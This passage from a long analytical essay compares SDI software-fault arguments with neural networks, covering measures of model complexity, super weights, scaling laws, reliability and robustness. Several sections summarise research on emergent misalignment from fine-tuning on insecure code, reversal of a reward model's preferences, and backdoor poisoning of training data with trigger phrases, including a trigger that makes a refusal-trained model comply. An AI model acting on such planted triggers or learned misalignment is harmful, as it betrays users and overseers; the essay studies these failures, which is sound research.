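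In a conventional program, engineers can often limit how far a fault spreads because they can list which parts of the program use a faulty module. These limits sometimes fail, as the critics of SDI feared and as happened with the Patriot's clock in 1991, but when someone finds a wrong line, they can usually work out what it affected. In contrast, nobody could have listed in advance which of GPT-4o's answers would change after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code.

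*Emergent Misalignment* dealt with a model that writes text, while *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a similar experiment on a reward model. After further training on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single domain, with the harmful answer marked as the better one, the reward model's preferences reversed in seven other domains. The reversal was more complete than when the researchers trained the underlying language model on the same data. Developers use reward models to train other models, so this reversal could do the same damage as Ziegler's flipped sign, even with every line of the code correct.

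Researchers deliberately made the data in these experiments consistently bad. Accidental mistakes would usually be rarer and less uniform. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI mixed good and bad examples and found that the broad change appeared only when roughly a quarter or more were bad, and that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to reverse it. Accidental contamination on that scale seems unlikely in a dataset that developers check, although experiments have shown that a few hundred documents can plant a hidden trigger in a model. Developers can also reverse a change only after noticing it, and Betley and colleagues found this one by asking questions unrelated to the model's training task.

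### Checking the trainer and checking the network

A short training program avoids the problem that Ralston and Myers described. The table below gives the chance that no faults remain if a program starts with Myers's density of six faults per thousand lines and testers find 99 per cent of them, using the same formula as before.

| Program | Faults in all | Left after finding 99% | Chance that none is left |
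|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT, 600 lines | 3.6 | 0.04 | 96% |
| nanochat, 8,000 lines | 48 | 0.5 | 62% |
| SDI, 10 million lines | 60,000 | 600 | practically zero |

The independence assumption is as doubtful here as it was for SDI, and 99 per cent may be optimistic for faults that never produce an error message. But one person can read all of nanoGPT in an afternoon, and thousands of people have run it. Developers can also try a training program on small networks before spending millions on a large one, while SDI's programmers had no comparable way to test their software before a war. The critics' first premise therefore largely fails for the code itself.

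The argument from size fails only for the training code. Mistakes can also enter when people choose what to reward, write instructions for the raters, and decide which documents to keep. Ettinger and colleagues pretrained Olmo 3 on 5.9 trillion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 34,000 years to read them all. The same person could look at every line of SDI's software, at one line a second, in about four months. So developers check samples of the data, use other programs to filter the rest, and look for remaining mistakes in the finished network's behaviour.

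## Does the number of parameters measure complexity?

Anyone can count a language model's parameters, even though its training data is too large to read in full. If the count measured how complicated a network's behaviour is, a trillion parameters would be a warning, much as ten million lines of code were for SDI. Statisticians long had good reason to treat it as a measure of complexity, because a formula with more adjustable numbers can fit more data, including random noise, and may then predict new cases badly.

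### How many patterns a network could fit

In 1971 the Soviet mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published a way to make this idea precise for rules that answer yes or no. A collection of such rules "shatters" a set of points if, for every possible way of labelling the points yes or no, at least one rule gives exactly those answers. The VC dimension of the collection is the size of the largest set it shatters.

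A rule that labels every number above *t* "yes" and all others "no" has one parameter. Moving *t* can give a single point either label, but it can never label the smaller of two points "yes" and the larger "no", so the rule's VC dimension is 1. A rule that labels numbers "yes" only between two adjustable numbers has a VC dimension of 2, because it can't label three points "yes", "no", "yes" in order. Rules that divide a plane with a straight line have three parameters and a VC dimension of 3.

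If the VC dimension is *d* and there are *n* training examples, the error on new examples from the same source will very probably exceed the training error by at most about √(*d*/*n*), leaving out constants and a logarithm. With a dimension of 100 and a million examples, that is one percentage point. If *d* is larger than *n*, the limit is above 100 per cent and therefore uninformative.

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, worked out how large the dimension can be for ReLU networks, the kind that replace negative numbers with zero between layers. For *W* parameters in *L* layers, the largest possible dimension *d* satisfies

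*c* · *WL* log(*W*/*L*) ≤ *d* ≤ *C* · *WL* log *W*

where *c* and *C* are constants. At a fixed depth, the dimension can therefore grow slightly faster than the number of parameters. Going from one million parameters to ten million raises the upper limit about 11.7 times.

To prove the lower limit, Bartlett and colleagues stored a row of labels in the binary digits of a single parameter and used later layers to read the digits out one block at a time. The labels yes, no, yes become 0.101 in binary, or 0.625 in decimal. One parameter can store many labels this way if it is precise enough. In an even more extreme textbook example, a rule that answers yes when sin(*wx*) is positive has one parameter and an infinite VC dimension, because a large enough *w* can make the wave match any labels on suitably chosen points. So even in this theory, the parameter count is a guide to capacity only among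 networks of a similar design.

### The same network with random labels

By 2016 practitioners were training networks with many more parameters than examples. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained a network with 1,649,402 parameters on 50,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Even if the network's VC dimension were no larger than its parameter count, the limit on the gap between training and test error would be about √33, or 570 per cent. The network fitted every training photograph and still classified about 86 per cent of new ones correctly.

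The team's next experiment was harder to explain away than the loose limit, which better mathematics might have tightened. They gave every training photograph a random label and trained the same network again with the same settings. It reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training photographs and 9.78 per cent on new ones, where guessing gives 10 per cent. Training took only slightly longer than before. Networks also fitted the training labels when the team replaced the photographs' pixels with noise. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, a bigger network learned 95.2 per cent of about a million random labels.

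The two CIFAR-10 runs used the same network, with the same number of parameters, and the same training code, but different labels. The network's error on new photographs was 14 per cent in one run and 90 per cent in the other. A measure that depends only on the network's design, such as the parameter count or the VC dimension, cannot account for this difference.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2*n* + *d* parameters can fit any labels on *n* examples, each consisting of *d* numbers. For 50,000 photographs of 3,072 numbers each, that is about 103,000 parameters, a sixteenth as many as their network had.

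One possible reply is that developers use regularisation, which discourages complicated solutions, for example by pushing the weights towards zero during training. This may shrink the set of functions a network can learn. When the team switched regularisation off, accuracy on new photographs fell only from about 89 to 86 per cent. But one of their networks could not fit random labels when its weights were pushed towards zero, so regularisation does restrict some networks.

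Theorists are still working on the result that networks can fit random labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that if the functions that training effectively chooses from were simple, the training error on random labels would have to be high. It is close to zero, so the functions are not simple, yet networks trained on real labels do well on new data. Any useful measure of complexity therefore has to describe the function a network has learned, not only the functions it could have learned.

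### Larger networks with smaller errors

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, trained models of increasing size on the same data and plotted the error on new examples. The error first fell and then rose, as textbooks predict, peaking at about the size where the model could just fit every training example. In larger models the error fell again, often below its earlier minimum. The researchers called this curve "double descent".

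The peak comes roughly where the number of parameters equals the number of examples times the number of outputs. In one experiment the team trained a two-layer network on 4,000 images of handwritten digits, with one output for each of the ten digits, so the peak should come at about 40,000 parameters. Each image has 784 pixels, so a network with *H* units in its middle layer has 785*H* + 10(*H* + 1) parameters. That count reaches 40,000 when *H* is about 50, which is roughly where the peak appeared.

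Belkin and colleagues explained the second fall with a smaller example. They fitted ten data points with functions built from 40 random pieces, and then from 4,000. Both kinds can pass through all ten points, and in each case the method picked the solution with the smallest coefficients. The function with 4,000 pieces was much smoother, and the team measured the size of its coefficients at 159, against 695 for the function with 40. A larger set of candidates contains simpler functions that fit the data, so a method that selects for simplicity can find better ones.

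Today's language models probably have too few parameters to reach the double descent peak. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 had about 840 pretraining tokens per parameter, so by this count it could not come close to fitting its data exactly. Belkin and colleagues said much the same of many networks trained on ImageNet. Double descent shows that the number of parameters can be a misleading measure of complexity, but it does not explain why very large language models work.

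Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran the most systematic test of parameter count in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained more than 10,000 image classifiers, varying seven settings such as width, depth and the size of the update steps. They stopped each run at the same training loss, so that nearly all the networks fitted their training data equally well. Then they checked whether each of about 40 proposed complexity measures ranked the networks in the same order as the generalisation gap, the difference between error on new data and error on training data.

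They scored the agreement using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the measure puts every pair of networks in the right order and −1 if it puts every pair in the wrong order.

| Measure | Changing only depth | Changing only width | All networks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.909 | −0.171 | −0.175 |
| VC dimension | −0.909 | −0.171 | −0.251 |
| Best variant of sharpness shown here | 0.824 | 0.269 | 0.484 |

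When two networks differed only in depth, the one with more parameters had the smaller gap about 95 per cent of the time, and when they differed only in width, about 59 per cent of the time. A good measure of complexity would have had positive scores. Sharpness, which measures how small a change to the parameters can make the network start making mistakes on its training data, did better. Its score of 0.484 means that it put about 74 per cent of pairs in the right order.

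Sharpness has not been a reliable replacement for parameter count. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures derived from those of Jiang and colleagues and found that each had at least one experimental setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change in generalization. *Position* (2025) argues that many such measures are fragile. These studies used fairly small image classifiers, so the numbers may not carry over to language models.

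### Counting the parameters a model uses

Statisticians have a different count, the effective number of parameters, which Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, adapted to measure predictions on new inputs. Many methods predict by taking a weighted sum of the training labels. If the weights for a new input *x* are *s*₁(*x*), *s*₂(*x*) and so on, the effective number of parameters at that input is

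*p*(*x*) = *n* × (*s*₁(*x*)² + *s*₂(*x*)² + … + *s*ₙ(*x*)²)

and the number for a set of inputs is the average of *p*(*x*) over them. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, and the method predicts by averaging the ten nearest. Ten weights are 0.1 and the rest are zero, so the squares add up to 0.1 and the effective number is 100. A method that copies the single nearest label has an effective number of 1,000, and one that averages all the labels has 1. A high number means that the prediction depends heavily on a few examples, including any errors in them.

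Curth and her co-authors used this count to re-examine the double descent that Belkin's team had found in methods other than neural networks, including decision trees. A decision tree sorts inputs into groups, called leaves, by a series of yes-or-no questions. Belkin's team first increased the number of leaves in one tree. When it could not grow any further, they added more trees and averaged the trees' predictions. Both steps add parameters, but the first makes predictions depend on fewer examples and the second makes them depend on more. Curth and her colleagues could move the peak or remove it by switching to the second step earlier.

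Linear regression showed a similar pattern. Once there were more parameters than examples, extra parameters improved the building blocks of the function without increasing how many the method fitted. Plotting error against the effective parameter count removed the second descent and restored the U-shaped curve that textbooks describe.

*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar, 2024) gives a way to approximate a neural network's predictions as weighted sums of the training labels. Each training update moves the parameters a little, so its effect on any prediction is nearly a linear function of the errors at that moment. When the network is trained with a squared loss, adding up these effects gives a weighted sum of the labels plus a term from the starting values. The approximation was close for networks trained with small step sizes.

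Jeffares and colleagues repeated a double-descent experiment on networks that tell cats from dogs. They traced the odd shape of the double-descent curve to a difference between the effective number of parameters on training photographs and the number on new ones. They found the same kind of difference in "grokking", in which a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later. The network's raw parameter count is the same at both points, so it does not reflect the change.

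The effective parameter count is a better measure of complexity than the raw count, but calculating it requires the slope of every prediction with respect to every parameter at every step of training. Jeffares and colleagues expect this to be impractical for extremely large networks unless someone finds further shortcuts. Nobody could calculate a trustworthy effective count today for Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

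### Limits that improve with compression

For language models, researchers have had more success with description length, which earlier gave a limit on how much information a training run can put into a network. It also gives a limit on error. Suppose someone can describe a trained network exactly in *K* bits, using a code chosen before seeing the data, and trained it on *n* independent examples. Then, except with a small probability *δ*, its error rate on new examples exceeds its training error by at most

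√((*K* ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*n*)

The guarantee depends on the length of a network's description, not on its number of parameters, so a huge network with a short description gets a better guarantee than a small one with a long description.

The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 takes up 14 gigabytes, or 112 billion bits, and its pretraining data has 5.9 trillion tokens. If each token were an independent example, the network's error rate in guessing the next token could be at most about 8 percentage points higher on new text than on its training text. Zip compression, which shrinks the file to 11 gigabytes, would lower this limit to about 7 points.

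But neighbouring words depend on each other, so this calculation isn't valid. Whole documents are closer to independent. At 1,000 tokens each, there would be 5.9 billion documents, and the limit would be 256 points, which is useless. Getting it below 100 would require describing the network in about 2 gigabytes.

Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used the document method in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023). (A bound is "vacuous" if it doesn't rule out any error rate.) They compressed the networks severely by training only a small set of numbers, from which a fixed procedure computed the changes to all the parameters. This gave the first useful bounds for language models, including networks with more than 800 million parameters. The bounds were better for larger networks because those networks represented the data more compactly.

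The follow-up paper, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), acknowledged that the compressed networks wrote ungrammatical text, so it was unclear what their guarantees meant for better networks. The new paper treated tokens rather than documents as the data points, accounted mathematically for the tokens' dependence on each other, and obtained useful limits for models of up to 70 billion parameters. Because there are so many more tokens than documents, the networks no longer needed such drastic compression.

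In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Andrew Gordon Wilson, a co-author of both papers, argued that double descent, the harmless fitting of noise and the success of very large networks are not peculiar to neural networks. He reproduced much of this behaviour with simple models, such as a polynomial with far more terms than data points and a heavier penalty on its higher terms. He also argued that these effects need no new theory, because guarantees like the one above already cover them.

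Wilson recommends letting a model be as flexible as possible while giving it a mild preference for simple solutions, which he calls a soft inductive bias. On this view, a network's parameter count reflects how many functions it could represent, while its complexity depends on which of those functions training tends to produce. He concedes that deep learning is distinctive in other ways, such as learning useful representations of its inputs.

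The formula supports Wilson on the central point, because any trained network with a short description gets a good limit, however many parameters it has. It doesn't explain why training finds such networks, which depends on facts about the data and the training method that no one has fully worked out.

### How many settings do equally well

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, measures a network's complexity by the fraction of possible parameter settings that give a low loss. If many settings work equally well, the data constrains the parameters only loosely, and the network is simpler than you would expect from its parameter count.

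Models with the same number of parameters can differ in how many parameter settings minimize the loss. For example, two toy models might each have two parameters, *a* and *b*, both between 0 and 1. The first has loss *a*² + *b*², which is zero only when both parameters are zero. The second has loss (*ab*)², which is zero when either parameter is zero, whatever the value of the other.

The region of the square with a loss below 0.0001 is about 700 times as large in the second model as in the first. In the first model, the point (*a*, *b*) has to lie within 0.01 of the corner. This region is a quarter circle with an area of π × 0.0001 / 4, or about 0.008 per cent of the square. In the second, *ab* has to be below 0.01. If *a* is below 0.01, every *b* meets this condition, which gives an area of 0.01. For larger *a*, *b* has to be below 0.01/*a*, and integrating this from *a* = 0.01 to *a* =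 1 gives 0.01 × ln 100, or about 0.046. The total is about 5.6 per cent of the square.

| Loss below | Share of the square, loss *a*² + *b*² | Share of the square, loss (*ab*)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% |

Each time the threshold becomes 100 times stricter, the share in the first model becomes 100 times smaller, while the share in the second becomes only about six or seven times smaller. The speed of this shrinking defines the local learning coefficient, written *λ*. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) gives the general law for the volume *V* of settings near a solution whose loss is below a small number *ε*:

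*V*(*ε*) ≈ *ε*^*λ* × (−log *ε*)^(*m*−1)

where *m* is a whole number that adds a slowly changing correction. In the first model *λ* is 1, half the number of parameters, which is the usual value for textbook models whose data fixes every parameter. In the second *λ* is ½ and *m* is 2. Its two parameters count for about as much as one.

The share can also be expressed in bits. Random guessing takes about 12,700 tries to find a setting with loss below 0.0001 in the first model and 18 in the second, so specifying one takes about 13.6 and 4.2 bits, respectively. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) makes this link between the coefficient and description length exact in theory, for networks and for long descriptions. It also compares practical ways of compressing networks and finds that networks with larger coefficients tend to be less compressible.

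*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the coefficient as a complexity measure for deep networks. It explains how a network with billions of parameters can be much simpler than its parameter count suggests. Nobody can work out the shares exactly for a real network, as we can for the toy square, so researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling settings near the trained one. The estimate depends on how wide a neighbourhood they choose, which makes the coefficient a less settled measure than a line count, on which two teams can agree.

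### Can one parameter be wrong?

These measures describe a whole network, but the critics of SDI worried about individual lines of code, any of which could contain a fault. Can a single parameter be wrong in that way?

The number of parameters usually does not measure complexity, because nobody can say what the right value of a single parameter is. In the toy model with loss (*ab*)², the settings *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0 and *a* = 0, *b* = 0.3 are both perfect, so whether 0.9 is a good value for *a* depends on *b*. Real networks can also compute the same function with many different parameter values. Swapping two units in a layer along with all their connections leaves the function unchanged. In a ReLU network, so does doubling the weights and constant feeding a unit and halving the weights leading out of it. A programmer can point to a faulty line and say what it should have been, but an engineer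 who finds a wrong output from a network cannot normally trace it to any one of its billions of parameters.

Networks also tolerate losing many of their parameters through pruning, which usually means setting the smallest ones to zero. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports a 2023 finding by Ajay Jaiswal and colleagues that developers can remove 30 to 50 per cent of the weights in a large pretrained model without retraining it. Performance collapses past a sharp threshold. Deleting even 1 per cent of a conventional program's lines would normally stop it from running.

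Networks can tolerate only so much pruning, and average scores can hide the damage. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) cut layers from language models that turn text into lists of numbers, for uses such as search. Cutting 30 to 50 per cent of the layers reduced performance only slightly. But performance fell sharply once a model had fewer than about a billion parameters left, and the number left predicted the result better than the share removed. Here the raw count was a rough measure of how much a network can store. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) found that pruned language models are more likely to get stuck repeating the same words, even after further training to repair the damage.

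Developers also store trained networks at lower precision, with 8 or 4 bits per weight instead of 16. This changes almost every parameter slightly but usually reduces performance very little. For example, if a block of weights lies between −0.1 and 0.1, four bits can represent 16 evenly spaced values about 0.013 apart, so rounding to the nearest one moves no weight by more than about 0.007. If each weight were like a line of code, this would be like changing almost every line of a program at once and finding that it still worked.

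A single unusual weight can make the other weights in its block less accurate. If one weight in the block is 2, the 16 values have to cover −0.1 to 2 and are 0.14 apart, so every other weight becomes either −0.1 or 0.04. Some methods therefore store the unusual weights separately at full precision.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that some weights matter far more than others. When they set a single weight of Llama-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, to zero, the model's average accuracy on seven standard tests fell from 70.1 to 35.1 per cent, and it wrote gibberish. When they kept that weight and zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights instead, accuracy was 69.2 per cent.

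The team called such numbers super weights. They found between one and six in each of the models they listed, all in the same type of weight matrix and nearly all in the early layers. The one in Llama-7B produces an enormous value that persists through all the later layers. It seems partly to hold down the probability of common words such as "the". Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81 per cent. Without the super weight, the most probable word was "the", at 9 per cent. Restoring the enormous value alone recovered only about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy, so the weight does something else that the team did not identify.

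Subramanian and colleagues confirmed the collapse in five models, using the positions that Yu and colleagues had published. In OLMo-1B, zeroing two of the 1.28 billion weights raised the perplexity, roughly the number of words the model is choosing between, from 13 to about 48,000. They then zeroed the largest weights of five other models, saw no effect, and concluded that the phenomenon is not universal. The test doesn't support that conclusion, because Yu and colleagues had found super weights by looking for spikes in the network's internal values, and had already shown that most of the largest weights are unimportant. The five models may contain super weights that the test missed.

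Something similar holds for networks that use only some of their parameters at a time, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. They divide many of their parameters into groups called experts and activate only a few experts for each piece of text. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are crucial to how such models work.

Super weights are the best evidence that a parameter can be like a line of code, since one wrong character destroyed Mariner 1 and zeroing one weight destroys Llama-7B's ability to write. But an error that zeroed one of Llama-7B's weights at random would have only about a 1 in 7 billion chance of hitting the super weight. In the earlier calculation for SDI, the most optimistic estimate of the chance that a given fault would be catastrophic was 1 in 60,000.

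A systematic operation such as rounding is more dangerous than a random error because it can affect the same weight every time. But a developer who damaged a super weight would see the model produce gibberish within seconds, whereas Parnas worried about faults that stay hidden until the system is used in battle.

The damage from deleting a super weight may also be repairable without restoring the weight. *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, describes deleting one super weight from OLMo-1B and training a small patch on a single row of weights. The patch recovered about 93 per cent of the lost performance, apparently through a different mechanism from the original. This is one person's experiment on one small model, but if the result holds up, a network can do even a super weight's job in other ways.

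### Average error and the fatal case

All the measures of generalisation in this literature describe an average. Belkin and colleagues define the error on new data as the expected loss over examples from the same source as the training data, and Jiang and colleagues define the generalisation gap in the same terms. The VC dimension limits how far the error rate in training can differ from the true error rate. The compression bounds also limit an average.

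A network can fail in a fatal case without noticeably raising its average error. Suppose one kind of input makes up one in a million of the examples, and the network always gets it wrong. Its average error rises by one in a million, which is far too little for any of these measures to detect. The limit of 8 percentage points worked out for Olmo 3 would allow a network to always fail on some kind of text, as long as that kind makes up less than 8 per cent of the text. The rare faults in IBM's software showed that counts of faults have the same weakness.

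The averages also apply only if new inputs come from the same source as the old ones. Nobody could have drawn a fair sample of Soviet attacks, and the attackers would have tried to send something the defence had not faced before. A network that made no mistakes on new data like its training data could still fail against a new type of decoy. So evidence that a trillion-parameter network is simple in the relevant sense removes a reason to expect frequent mistakes, but it does not answer the critics' question about the first battle.

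The effective number of parameters comes closest to an exception, since engineers can calculate it for a single input. From a high value, they could infer that the network's answer depends on only a few training examples, but not whether the answer is right. To calculate it for a missile attack, they would also need to know in advance what the sensors would detect, and Parnas thought nobody could know that.

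## Do networks with more parameters fail more often?

In ordinary programs, the number of faults grows roughly in proportion to length. Larger language models, by contrast, make fewer mistakes on average than smaller ones, as long as they also get more data and computation. Developers have spent billions of dollars on larger models for this reason.

### Error falls as networks grow

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the trend. The team, mostly at OpenAI, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text, and then measured the loss on text it had held back. With plenty of data, the loss fell with the number of parameters *N* as

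*L*(*N*) = (*N*₀/*N*)^0.076

where *N*₀ is a constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³ that depends on how the team split its text into tokens. This is a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size. Doubling *N* multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95.

| Size multiplied by | Faults in a program of constant fault density | Loss of a language model with ample data |
|---|---|---|
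| 2 | × 2 | × 0.95 |
| 10 | × 10 | × 0.84 |
| 1,000 | × 1,000 | × 0.59 |

By this formula, a model with a million parameters has a loss of about 4.0 (a perplexity of about 55), and one with a billion has a loss of about 2.4 (a perplexity of about 11).

The improvement is steady but slow, since halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. The loss also can't fall to zero, because nobody can predict every next word. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore adds a floor to the law, *L* = *L*∞ + *AC*^(−*α*), where *C* can be the model's size, the amount of data or the computation spent on training, and *L*∞ is the loss that remains however large *C* gets.

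The law also fails if the parameters grow but the data does not. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a second formula that includes the amount of data. For their smallest dataset, 22 million tokens, it gives a loss of about 4.3 with a million parameters and 4.05 with a billion, so almost all the benefit of a thousandfold increase disappears. They estimated that a model eight times as large needs about five times as much data to avoid losing this benefit.

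Later work gave data a larger role. A 2022 formula by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, described in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024), has one term for error from too few parameters and another for error from too little data. They concluded that training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. The smaller Olmo 3 model was trained on about 840, so developers do not treat the ratio as a rule.

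All these figures are averages over ordinary text. Kaplan's team found that larger models also improved on books and Wikipedia, at about the same rate as on web text. That is some evidence that the gains carry over to new material, though books and Wikipedia are not very different from web text.

### Larger models answer more questions, rightly and wrongly

A falling average failure rate can hide a change in how a model fails. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from OpenAI's GPT family, Meta's LLaMA family and the BLOOM family. Published sizes ranged from 350 million to 176 billion parameters. The models had to add numbers, solve anagrams, name the largest city near a given place, answer science questions and carry out office tasks such as rescheduling a conference agenda. The team worded each kind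 of question in 15 ways.

Zhou's team sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant answers included refusals, evasions and text that did not answer the question. The larger and more heavily trained models gave more correct answers, and their answers depended less on how the question was worded. But they also avoided far fewer questions, with GPT-4 avoiding almost none, and gave wrong answers to many questions that earlier models had avoided.

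Suppose a small model gets 20 questions out of 100 right, gets 20 wrong and leaves 60 unanswered, while a large one gets 60 right, gets 35 wrong and leaves 5 unanswered. The large model gives three times as many right answers, but also nearly twice as many wrong ones. Which model is more reliable depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. For someone who will act on the answer without checking it, the small model may be safer.

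The paper's title is still a little unfair to the larger models. Some of the small models' avoidance was text that made no sense as a reply, not caution, though it did at least show users that the model had failed.

More troublingly, the team found almost no level of difficulty at which a model could be relied on, although errors were rarer on easy questions than on hard ones. No LLaMA model got 60 per cent of the easiest questions right, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might still fail at "Add 3913 and 92". In a separate study, people often accepted wrong answers, even on questions they would have considered easy.

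Users can't easily learn to avoid failures that don't follow a pattern they can recognise, which weakens one of Parnas's reasons for trusting software in everyday use.

The newest models in the main study date from 2023, and Zhou and colleagues left out those that use tools or reason at length before answering. They later collected examples of similar failures from o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1, but hand-picked examples don't show how often such failures happened. Current models are far more capable, and the study gives no estimate of their error rates.

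### Parameters, data and later training

Zhou's study also shows that parameter count alone determines little about how a model fails. It includes nine pairs of models from the LLaMA and BLOOM families. The two models in each pair have the same number of parameters and the same initial training, but developers trained one of them further to follow instructions. The further-trained models avoided far fewer questions and gave many more wrong answers.

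Models of similar size can also differ greatly in training data and computation. Training takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. For each parameter and token, making a prediction takes about two operations and working out the update takes about four.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
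| GPT-3 curie, 2020 | 6.7 billion | 300 billion | 1.2 × 10²² |
| Llama 2 7B, 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 davinci, 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Llama 2 70B, 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.1 × 10²³ |

These figures come from Zhou and colleagues. The largest Llama 2 has less than half as many parameters as the largest GPT-3, but Meta used more than twice as much computation to train it, so comparing their failure rates would not isolate the effect of parameter count.

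For many of the most capable models, outsiders can't make the comparison. Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Ai2 publish parameter counts for the models they release for download, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published them for their flagship models. Zhou's team had no figure for GPT-4, and its figure for GPT-3.5-turbo was an inference that OpenAI had not confirmed.

Studies that rank closed models by size may rely on guesses about those sizes. *Language in vivo vs. in silico* tested Bard, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 on judging whether sentences were grammatical. ChatGPT-4, which the researchers took to be the largest, did best, while Bard, supposedly the smallest, did about as well as ChatGPT-3.5. Three models from two companies, with sizes that are partly guesses, are weak evidence for or against the idea that larger networks fail more often.

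### Why smoothness may need more parameters

Parnas trusted analogue machines because small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. The Lipschitz constant measures this property as the steepest rate at which a function's output can change. If the constant is 28, moving the input by 0.01 can move the output by up to 0.28. An image classifier with a large constant might change its answer after an alteration too slight for a person to notice.

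Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that networks may need many parameters to avoid this. Suppose there are *n* training examples of *d* numbers each, the labels contain some random noise, and a network with *p* parameters fits the labels more closely than the noise should allow. Then its Lipschitz constant is very probably at least about

√(*nd*/*p*)

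leaving out logarithms and a factor that depends on the noise and the closeness of the fit.

The proof works by counting functions. In a space with many dimensions, a function with a small Lipschitz constant *L* has nearly the same value at most points, so the chance that one such function, chosen in advance, matches *n* random labels is at most about e^(−*nd*/*L*²). A network with *p* parameters can represent only about e^*p* noticeably different functions. For any of them to have a reasonable chance of matching the labels, *p* must be at least about *nd*/*L*², which means *L* must be at least about √(*nd*/*p*).

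For example, MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. A network with 60,000 parameters might have just enough to fit the labels, but its Lipschitz constant would be at least about √784, or 28. Lowering that minimum to 1 would take 784 times as many parameters, or about 47 million.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the theorem with another team's experiments on deliberately altered images of handwritten digits. Accuracy in those experiments jumped from about 10 to 90 per cent at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95 per cent at about 3 million. Because handwritten digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, Bubeck and Sellke replaced *d* with a guess of between 15 and 150, which gave 1 to 10 million parameters. They called the comparison "highly speculative". For ImageNet, similar reasoning gave 10 to 100 billion parameters. Networks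 trained to resist such alterations had 0.1 to 1 billion at the time.

If the theorem applies, a small network that fits noisy data too closely must be jumpy, meaning that a slight change in its input can change its output sharply, whereas a large network can be smooth. This reverses the old argument that every additional line of code is another chance for a surprise. But the theorem only gives a minimum for how jumpy a network must be, so training may still produce a jagged solution even when extra parameters make a smooth one possible.

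The theorem does not directly cover today's language models either. They have far too few parameters to fit all their training text, so they don't meet the condition about fitting noise. The original version also assumes that training examples are independent. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends it to other cases, including data in which each example depends on the one before, as words in a text do, but keeps the condition about fitting noise.

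In experiments reported in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Nikolaus Howe and colleagues found that larger language models were not consistently harder to attack unless developers had trained them on examples of attacks. The researchers also warned against drawing conclusions from tests that fix the amount of computation an attacker uses, because a real attacker can use more, and a network that resisted the weaker attack might then fail.

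### A fixed number of bad documents

The strongest evidence that larger models could be more exposed concerns attacks on their training data. An attacker who can put documents on the web may be able to plant a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when the model reads a particular trigger phrase. Researchers used to assume that the attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison because they train on more data.

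In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens, so that a poisoned model would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

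A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference to the attack. The 250 documents were 0.0035 per cent of the 600-million-parameter model's standard training data and 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's. Poisoning during later training followed the same pattern. When Souly's team trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests, the number of poisoned examples, rather than their share of the data, determined whether a trigger would make it comply.

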